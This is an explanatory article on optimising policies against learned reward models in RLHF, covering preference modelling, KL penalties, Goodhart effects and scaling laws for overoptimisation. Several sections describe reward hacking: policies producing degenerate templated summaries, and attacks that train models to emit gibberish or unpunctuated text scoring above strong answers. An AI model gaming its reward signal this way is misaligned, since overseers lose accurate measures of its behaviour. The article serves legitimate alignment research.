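# Optimising a Learned Reward Model Without Leaving Plausible Behaviour

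## Reward models and the behaviour they can judge

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a piece of behaviour and returns a number estimating how good people would find it. Engineers train one when they can recognise what they want but cannot write a formula for it, as with a helpful answer to a medical question or a well-scrambled egg. Most people can still say which of two attempts is better, and hundreds or thousands of these choices are enough to train a network to predict others. Engineers then train a second system to produce behaviour that scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, and it remains one of several stages in training large language models.

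A reward model's score can be trusted only for behaviour similar to the examples people compared to train it. A system that optimises the score hard tends to move away from such behaviour and settle on behaviour where the score is wrong. The problem is to get the benefit of optimisation without this drift.

### How comparisons become a score

The basic unit is the trajectory, one complete piece of behaviour. For a robot or a game-playing program, it is a sequence $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, where each state $s_t$ describes the situation and each action $a_t$ is what the system did in it. For a language model, it is a written response to a prompt, and for an image generator, it is the image together with the steps that produced it.

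In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set the pattern that later work follows. They cut the trajectories of simulated robots and Atari games into clips one to two seconds long and showed contractors two clips at a time. The contractors picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them, taking three to five seconds per answer on average. With about 700 answers, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as when trained on the task's real reward function. With 900 answers, gathered in under an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which a reward function seems hard to write by hand.

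To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ is the reward model's score for A. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of the game. Suppose the network gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-0.8})$, about 0.69. The loss for this comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picked A, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the person picked B, it is $-\ln 0.31 \approx 1.17$, and the correction to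 the network's weights is larger. Training repeats this over the whole set of comparisons until the average loss stops falling. For text, engineers usually start from an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a single number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

The formula implies that a large enough gap in reward makes a person's choice certain, but people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten was random, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 0.95.

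More importantly, the loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no predicted choice, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, discusses what this leaves undetermined. Suppose a rater prefers a cautious answer to a medical question over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. That label does not determine how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how the same rater would judge two much longer answers. Many comparisons together narrow the possibilities, but only for the kinds of answer they include. The network still scores other kinds of answer, but no label has constrained those scores.

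### Optimising a policy against the score

The system under optimisation is the policy. Formally it is a probability distribution over actions given the current state, $\pi(a \mid s)$; for a chatbot, it is a distribution over responses given a prompt. A policy acting in an environment produces each trajectory with a definite probability:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

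The first factor is the probability of the starting state. Inside the product, $\pi$ gives the probability of the policy's choice and $p$ gives the probability of the environment's response to it. Optimisation can change only the $\pi$ factors. In the usual chatbot setting, the environment contributes almost nothing because the episode ends once the policy has responded to the prompt.

Reinforcement learning then repeats a loop in which the policy produces trajectories, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well. Best-of-n uses the same scores with less compute, by drawing n outputs from a policy and keeping the one with the highest score.

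In language-model training, this loop starts from a model that has already learned to write competent responses, mostly by imitating text. Engineers keep a frozen copy of that model, called the reference policy, for comparison. The 2017 robots had no equivalent because their policies began as random networks, so keeping them close to their starting point would have been useless.

The proxy reward $\hat r$ is the score that the reward model returns, and the true reward $R$ measures what the designers actually want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the approach as separating "what to achieve" from "how to achieve it": the reward model represents the user's intentions, and the policy finds a way to fulfil them. This separation works only to the extent that the reward model represents those intentions correctly. The task is to find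 a policy with a high average $R(\tau)$ when the designers can compute only $\hat r(\tau)$ for each new trajectory $\tau$.

Experiments still need a way to measure $R$ to tell success from failure. Christiano and colleagues mostly worked with tasks that had a built-in score, which they hid from the policy and used for grading. Open-ended text has no such score, so researchers often train a larger reward model, freeze it, and treat its scores as $R$. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) uses a "gold" evaluator like this, trained on labels derived from human data. A gold model makes errors of its own, so fresh human judgements are a better check where a project can afford them.

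### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Most methods need a number for the distance between the optimised policy and the reference policy. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible outputs $y$, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Take a prompt with only two possible answers. The reference policy gives the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. After optimisation the policy gives each with probability 0.5. Then

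$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

If the policy had not changed, the divergence would be zero. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37 nats, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although people in the field call it one. With the optimised policy first, as here, the divergence most heavily penalises putting probability where the reference policy had almost none. If the reference had given the second answer a probability of 0.001, the divergence for the same 50-50 policy would be 2.76 nats, and with a reference probability of zero it would be infinite.

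Engineers can't sum over every possible response to a real prompt, so, as Lambert explains, they sample responses from the current policy, compute the log-probability of each under both policies, and average the difference.

### Three meanings of "plausible"

Papers on this subject often refer to a manifold of plausible trajectories. A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly with many dimensions, inside a larger space, like the surface of a globe in three-dimensional space. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels is a list of 786,432 numbers. A list filled in at random almost always produces static, and the lists that look like photographs form something like a thin sheet in the space of all lists. Movement is similar, because momentum and joint limits tie each moment to the next, so most sequences of positions describe nothing that a body could do.

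*Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2026), a paper on robot planning, assumes there is a smooth surface, or manifold, such that a recorded trajectory falls within a small distance $\delta$ of it with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. For text the manifold is only an analogy, since a response is a string of discrete symbols and there is no smooth path from one word to another.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish two senses of "plausible". A trajectory is possible if it obeys the robot's mechanics, and likely if expert demonstrations also support it. Neither sense involves the reward model. Using a learned reward adds a third test, whether the reward model's training data cover the trajectory.

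A trajectory is likely if a reference policy, or a generative model trained on recorded behaviour, gives it appreciable probability. Likelihood is appealing largely because it comes in degrees and software can compute or approximate it. KL divergence depends only on likelihood.

A behaviour is covered if the comparisons used to train the reward model included trajectories similar enough to it for the score to be meaningful. There is no standard formula for how similar they must be. The closest substitute is a comparison of error rates. Zhao defines a reward model's generalisation gap as the difference between its prediction quality on the distribution that supplied the labels and on the distribution that the optimised policy produces.

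Behaviour is possible if the world allows it. A robot's arm must not pass through the table, and a language model's response must at least be readable as language, which rules out the endless repetition or stray symbols that a badly optimised model can produce.

A robot arm might reach for a cup, close its gripper a centimetre short and lift nothing. This movement is possible, and it is also likely if the reference policy learned by imitation and often misses. But if the reward model's training data contains mainly successful grasps, it does not cover the miss, and the reward model may well score it as a success. *Position* (2026) argues that good reward models for robots need data on bad behaviour, and finds high predicted rewards where that data is missing. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models it examined ordered 72 to 77 per cent of pairs as people did, which is respectable for telling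 clearly different outcomes apart but leaves plenty of room for misjudging near misses.

The tests also give different results for Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. Leike and colleagues cite it as a move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game. It was possible and very good, but a policy that only imitated human players would have been unlikely to play it. A rule that forbids unlikely behaviour forbids such moves along with nonsense. Conversely, Lee and Choi (2025) point out in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* that generative models which draft a whole trajectory at once can produce physically implausible ones, much as image generators produce visual artefacts. A policy acting in a real environment cannot do this, because the environment, rather than the model, supplies each next state.

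Of the three, coverage most directly affects whether the proxy reward is right, and it is the hardest to check. Researchers usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines as the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Accuracy therefore depends on the set of pairs as well as the reward model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared accuracy on a public benchmark, RewardBench2, with accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set. Benchmark accuracy was a much worse predictor of which reward model would yield the better language model, and the correlation was negative. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* likewise warns that agreement with labels on a fixed dataset does not establish reliable preferences on responses that a policy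 produces later.

In an early example, Christiano and colleagues collected labels for the game Pong only at the start of training, and the reward model captured only part of the goal. The resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. These rallies were all possible in Pong, but the labelled clips had come from a policy that played quite differently.

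Coverage mostly cannot be computed, so many methods control likelihood instead, in the hope that this also controls coverage. One reason Zhao gives for penalising KL divergence is that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. Using likelihood in place of coverage is reasonable when people compared outputs of the reference policy, but less so when the outputs they compared came from other models or an older version of the policy.

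### Where a constraint can act

Engineers can constrain this procedure at several points. They can penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty of this kind. They can leave the policy unchanged and limit n in best-of-n, which restricts how hard the selection pushes on the proxy reward. If they have some estimate of where the reward model is uncertain, they can lower the reward there, so that an unfamiliar trajectory needs a higher original score to be selected. They can also search for high scores only among trajectories to which a generative model of recorded behaviour assigns high probability. Or they can leave the optimiser some freedom, ask people to compare the trajectories that the optimised policy now produces, and retrain the reward model on their answers, which extends the coverage of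 the training data instead of keeping the policy within it.

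## Why the highest-scoring output is often an error

Suppose a reward model overrates some outputs and underrates others, and its errors average out to zero. The highest-scoring output out of a thousand is still likely to be one that it overrated. An output can score highly because it is good or because the model overrated it, and usually both contribute to the top score. The same effect occurs in auctions, where it is called the winner's curse because the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

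This kind of luck wastes some of the optimisation but does no harm by itself. Harm comes when the reward model's errors are much larger for some outputs than for others, and it gets worse when the policy can learn to produce the outputs with large errors.

### Selection on a noisy score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) starts with the simplest case, in which the proxy reward of a randomly drawn output is $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the true reward and $Z$ is an error independent of it. Both $X$ and $Z$ are normally distributed with mean zero. We want to know the average true reward of outputs whose proxy reward is $\hat x$.

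To find out, split $X$ into a multiple of the score and a remainder, $X = k\hat X + (X - k\hat X)$, and choose $k$ so that the remainder has zero covariance with the score:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X - k\hat X,\ \hat X) = \mathrm{Var}(X) - k\,[\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)] = 0$$

For normal variables, zero covariance implies independence. Knowing the score therefore tells us nothing about the remainder, whose average stays at zero, and only the first part is left:

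$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\ \hat x$$

The fraction is the shrinkage factor. If the true reward has variance 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the factor is $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$, and an output that scores 2 has an expected true reward of 1.6. If the error has the same variance as the true reward, the factor is 0.5, and half of any apparent gain is expected to be error. Gao and colleagues describe optimisation effort as divided between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances.

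The factor is always positive, and it is the same at every score. A higher score therefore always means a higher expected true reward. Someone who pushed the score up without limit would get less than the score promised, but would never make the output worse. So this kind of noise can't explain overoptimisation, in which the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues did see it fall in their experiments, and concluded that either the errors were not of this form or something else was going on as well. (Their result also holds approximately for errors confined to a narrow range. It can fail when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous mistakes are far more common than a normal distribution allows.)

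### Larger errors where data are thin

The formula assumes that the error is equally large for every output, but a real reward model is more accurate on outputs that resemble its training comparisons. A small change to the example shows how much this matters.

Suppose 99.9 per cent of outputs are familiar, with an error standard deviation of 0.5 as before, and the other 0.1 per cent are unusual, with an error standard deviation of 3. The true reward has mean zero and variance 1 in both groups, so the unusual outputs are equally good on average but harder to judge. The shrinkage factor for unusual outputs is $1/(1 + 9) = 0.1$. At a score of 5, a familiar output has an expected true reward of 4.0 and an unusual one has 0.5.

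| Outputs scoring above | How common | Share from the unusual group | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 27 | 0.7% | 1.95 |
| 3 | 1 in 260 | 4.5% | 2.58 |
| 4 | 1 in 3,600 | 37% | 2.35 |
| 5 | 1 in 16,000 | 94% | 0.86 |
| 6 | 1 in 35,000 | 99.9% | 0.73 |

A score of 5 is about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean for familiar outputs, which almost never reach it, but only 1.6 above the mean for unusual ones. Unusual outputs therefore make up nearly all of the highest scorers, even though the group is tiny. As the threshold rises, the average true reward increases, peaks, and then falls well below its value at a threshold of 2. This overoptimisation occurs even though a higher score still means a better output within each group. The earlier guarantee does not apply because the error across the two groups combined is not normally distributed.

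An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem. A random sample of a thousand outputs contains one unusual output on average, and including the unusual group only raises the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.259.

The example probably understates the problem in two ways. Outputs unlike anything a competent reference policy writes tend to be worse than average, which would make the fall steeper. A reward model's errors on unfamiliar outputs are also often systematic. Gao and colleagues cite answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may give ever higher scores to ever longer answers, even when the extra words add nothing. They had seen optimised policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

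Gao and colleagues relate both effects to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Using borrowed terms, they call selecting for noise "regressional" Goodhart and the breakdown outside the training distribution "extremal" Goodhart. They expect the extremal kind to cause most of the fall in true reward, but this is their interpretation of the curves, since they did not separate the two effects experimentally.

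### Search finds what sampling would miss

About one in 16,000 outputs drawn at random from the two groups would score above 5. Reinforcement learning needs fewer draws to find one, because each update uses outputs from a policy that earlier updates have already shifted towards high scores. After enough updates, an error that was very rare under the reference policy can become the trained policy's normal output.

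Research on image classifiers had already found extreme cases of this. A classifier gives a probability for each label an image could have, and a search can maximise the probability of a chosen label just as a policy maximises a reward. By 2014 researchers knew that a change too small for people to see could make a network label a photograph of a lion as a library. The altered image, called an adversarial example, is very close to a real photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) looked for misclassified images that were far from any photograph, which they called fooling images.

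"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" mainly used an evolutionary algorithm. For each label, the algorithm stored the image that the classifier assigned to that label with the most confidence. It then altered a stored image at random and kept the new version for any label where it raised the classifier's confidence. With a network trained on handwritten digits, the algorithm took fewer than 50 rounds to produce images that looked like static but that the network classified as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence.

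A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 rounds of changing pixels independently, the median confidence was only about 22 per cent, though 45 categories reached 99 per cent or more. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved small formulas that draw regular patterns, and the median rose to 88 per cent in 5,000 rounds. Following the network's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase confidence, also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99 per cent confidence. Since the network was the same each time, a failed attack can reflect the search method as much as the network.

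Many of the patterned images shared visual features with the object named by their label. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Repeating such a feature many times often raised the classifier's confidence slightly, although no real photograph repeats it like that. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier only learns boundaries between categories. These boundaries divide the whole space of possible images, so the region labelled "starfish" is much larger than the part that contains starfish photographs. Confidence can be very high deep inside the region, far from both the boundary and the data. They suggested that a model of how probable an image is could discount these cases, but the generative models of 2014 were not good enough to test this on photographs.

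Reward models for text have the same weakness.

### What this looks like in text

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give an early example in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and included samples from a policy that they had deliberately optimised too far, to a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point. One poster had written a plain sentence about being 28 and wanting to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ends with an obscene plea for a change of policy.

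The policy had converged on a template. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent arrangement and a colleague who watched Netflix all day each contain the words "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and then complain about something "negatively effecting" the writer's life. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. The text is recognisable, unlike a fooling image. It includes the conflict, the consequences and the request for help, as a good summary of such a post might, but in a form that no one would choose.

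The final reward models from the same project did well on more natural text. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time. When they compared summaries with slightly improved versions, it preferred the improved version 83 per cent of the time, close to the 84 per cent for human evaluators. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, it preferred the improved version only 63 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for people. These figures don't directly explain the broken summaries, which came from optimising an earlier version of the reward model, but they show that a reward model can make fine distinctions between ordinary summaries and still have a bias that an optimiser could exploit.

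Reward models have improved a great deal since 2020, but search still finds text that they badly overrate. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a reward model that had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They had a language model write a response, then used a fixed table to replace almost every token (a word or piece of a word) with another chosen at random. The reward model scored the scrambled text, and they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to raise that score. The attack required only the scores, not the reward model's weights.

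The scrambled responses scored an average of −18.15 before training and +43.78 after it, while reference answers written by GPT-5 averaged +17.48. All 800 test responses scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attacker repeated programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with scraps of several languages. This response scored 43.75, while the GPT-5 story scored 30.63. The same method worked on a second reward model built on a different language model, where about 93 per cent of responses scored higher than the reference.

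Zhang and colleagues also scored random sequences of tokens. These averaged −3.42, and none beat a GPT-5 answer. The reward model therefore scored most gibberish correctly, and testing it on random strings would not have revealed the problem. Only a small set of strings scored high, and finding them took a search. In a variant of the attack, even the first 1,792 tokens of the winning string scored only about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 scored above 30.

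An ordinary training run would probably not end up at these strings, because the replacement table started the search in gibberish and Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual KL penalty. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to normal conditions. They trained an ordinary chat model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. More than 80 per cent of their attacks succeeded against each of three leading reward models, which gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text inserted in the middle.

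They also measured how often ordinary optimisation finds such errors, using a gold reward model as the judge. Under their strict criterion, an attack counted only if the response scored above average on the proxy and in the bottom few per cent on the gold score. Their targeted search met this criterion on every test prompt. Ordinary optimisation, run for three times as many steps as gave the best results, met it only 1.3 per cent of the time. That figure understates the damage from running too long, because milder overoptimisation doesn't meet the criterion.

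### Low average error, high regret

Low test error is weaker evidence of reliability for a reward model than for most networks, because optimising against the reward model changes the data it scores. In a 2025 post on their paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues explain what a low average error does and does not guarantee.

They measure failure by regret. If $J(\pi)$ is the average total true reward that a policy earns, its regret is

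$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max J - J(\pi)}{\max J - \min J},$$

where the maximum and minimum are over all policies. The best possible policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. Now fix a tolerated average error $\epsilon$, as a fraction of the range of the true reward, and a regret limit $L$. Fluri and colleagues call a training distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most $\epsilon$ on it leads to an optimal policy with regret below $L$.

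Suppose that harmful answers in one odd style make up 0.01 per cent of the training distribution. A reward model could score everything else exactly right but place this style just above the best acceptable answer. Its average error would be about 0.0001 of the reward range, which most engineers would consider excellent, yet the policy that maximises its score would give only harmful answers. In Fluri and colleagues' example, the harmful answer has a cat emoji in place of every space.

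Adding examples of that style to the training data corrects the error for that style, but there may be many others. If the tolerated error $\epsilon$ is 1 per cent and there are 100 harmful styles that don't overlap, at least one must make up 1 per cent or less of the training data. The same construction then works for that style, however the engineers distribute the data. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that no training distribution is safe when there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies whose behaviour never overlaps.

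There is a positive result too. If the training distribution gives every possible action in every situation some probability, then a small enough average error does guarantee low regret. For a single prompt with a single response, their sufficient condition simplifies to

$$\epsilon < \frac{L \cdot \min D}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where $\min D$ is the probability of the rarest response in the training distribution. To keep regret below 0.1 when the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, the average error must be below about $7 \times 10^{-8}$ of the reward range. Most possible responses to a real prompt are far rarer than one in a million. Fluri and colleagues show that the general bound is tight to within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so better mathematics would not rescue it.

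They show that RLHF with a KL penalty can still produce high regret if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives a low enough probability to some bad response. Comparison data rarely include such a response, so a wrong score for it adds almost nothing to the average error. The score has no upper limit, so it can be high enough to outweigh the penalty.

All of these are worst-case results. They show that a bad reward model consistent with the training data exists, but leave open whether training would ever produce it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks often do much better than worst-case theory guarantees, and do not claim to know how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. Attacks on current reward models show that trained networks do give very high scores to some terrible text. However, the theorems are about policies that fully maximise their objective,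 and engineers can stop a real run much earlier.

### Training a new policy on an old reward model

If a reward model is accurate only for some behaviour, it could work well for one policy and fail for another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in simulated control in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They first trained a policy and a reward model together, as Christiano and colleagues did, comparing clips of the policy's latest behaviour. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from a random start. They used a known true reward both to label the comparisons and to do the final grading.

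One of McKinney and colleagues' tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. They varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new policies on each. When the first policy trained for longer, it performed better, but the new policies performed worse.

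McKinney and colleagues suspect that this happens because reward models from the longer runs had too few examples of the movements between failing and running well. A random policy has to go through that stage, but the first policy had already got past it. In the 8-million-step run they examined, nearly all the clips showed good running, while those from a 1-million-step run covered the range from bad to good more evenly. They did not see a significant effect of training length in their other, simpler environment.

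That environment has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the true reward is for staying in the inner room. The first policies spent most of their time there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room, and the reward model's scores for it were largely arbitrary. Sometimes a spot in the outer room scored higher than anywhere in the inner one. The new policy could then head for that spot and earn almost no true reward. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the first policy, and almost as many did much worse.

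When McKinney and colleagues averaged the scores of five separately trained networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first one. The average had lower false peaks in the outer room. The first policies performed about the same with one network as with five, so testing only those would have missed the difference between the single network and the average.

Both tasks are much simpler than writing text, and language-model policies don't start from random behaviour. Still, one reason to learn a reward function is to reuse it, perhaps with a better training algorithm or a different kind of policy. The first policy's good behaviour is weak evidence that reuse will work, because a new policy may encounter situations that the old comparisons didn't include.

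## Measuring how much optimisation a reward model can bear

Engineers want to know how far they can optimise a policy before its true reward peaks, and what affects when that happens. Finding out requires measuring true reward many times during training, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of human judges.

### The gold-model experiment

Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that preceded ChatGPT. They had a language model write pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions. They then labelled 100,000 of these pairs, marking the response that the gold model scored higher as the better one. They trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of the labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

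They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and, separately, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO runs had no KL penalty in all but one set of experiments. They measured the gold score throughout but never gave it to the optimiser. They set the starting policy's average score to zero, and the gold scores had a variance of 1, so a gold score of 0.5 means an improvement of half a standard deviation.

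The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold curve in terms of $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. (For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its root behaves more like an ordinary distance.) Two formulas fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

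A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it start falling sooner. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and the optimiser, so each formula has its own pair. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas as empirical fits after trying several alternatives. The second has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so they doubt that it holds for very small distances.

### Where the peak lies

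Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the distance at which the gold score is highest. For best-of-n,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

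With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.12$, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 0.75, where $d = 2.5$ and the KL divergence is 6.25 nats. With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score for reinforcement learning peaks at 0.90, where $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ and the KL divergence is about 20 nats.

Someone who misses the peak loses a share of the gain that depends only on how far off they are, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

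| Distance, as a multiple of $d^*$ | KL, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 96% | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |

Missing the best distance by a small amount does little harm. Doubling it does much more harm than halving it, so it is better to stop early when the location of the peak is uncertain.

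### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n needs no sampling to estimate its KL divergence. Rank every response the reference policy might give by proxy reward, and let $u$ be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random draw has a uniformly distributed $u$. The best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

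because the average of $\ln u$ under that density is $-1/n$. For $n = 1{,}000$ this gives $6.91 - 1.00 = 5.91$ nats, and for $n = 60{,}000$ it gives $11.00 - 1.00 = 10.00$ nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it by running the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$. The curve extrapolated well over the extra four nats.

The calculation assumes that no single response has an appreciable probability. Otherwise the formula is only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as one. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the rarer one scores higher. The divergence cannot exceed $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats however large $n$ is, because best-of-n can at most choose the rarer answer every time. The formula gives 5.9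 nats at $n = 1{,}000$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a tighter estimate for these cases, based on the chosen response's probability.

Since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, best-of-n needs a lot of compute long before it does disastrous harm. With the invented coefficients above, the peak is at about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats of divergence, or about 200 billion samples per prompt.

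### What moves the peak

Larger reward models can bear more optimisation. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a modest change in $\beta$ moves it a long way. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, reducing $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 7 nats to 20 and raises the best gold score from 0.68 to 0.90. It is therefore risky to predict the peak of a new run from rough estimates of the coefficients.

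More data also helped, but only past about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. Random guessing gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the average gain over the reference policy can't exceed

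$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The first term comes from a general inequality between KL divergence and averages, which here limits the gain to at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This would explain why the gold score initially rises roughly in proportion to $d$.

The second term comes from counting relevant responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. The optimiser can at best pick the top one of those $2pM$, and the best of $m$ normal draws is about $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ standard deviations above the mean. The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 nats.

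To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 57 per cent for a straight line in $M$. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the evidence from that proxy is much stronger for slow growth than for the square root. The square root did fit better for the larger proxies. The law assumes independent rewards, but in a real reward model a label for one response also affects the scores of similar ones. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human labels or a trained policy.

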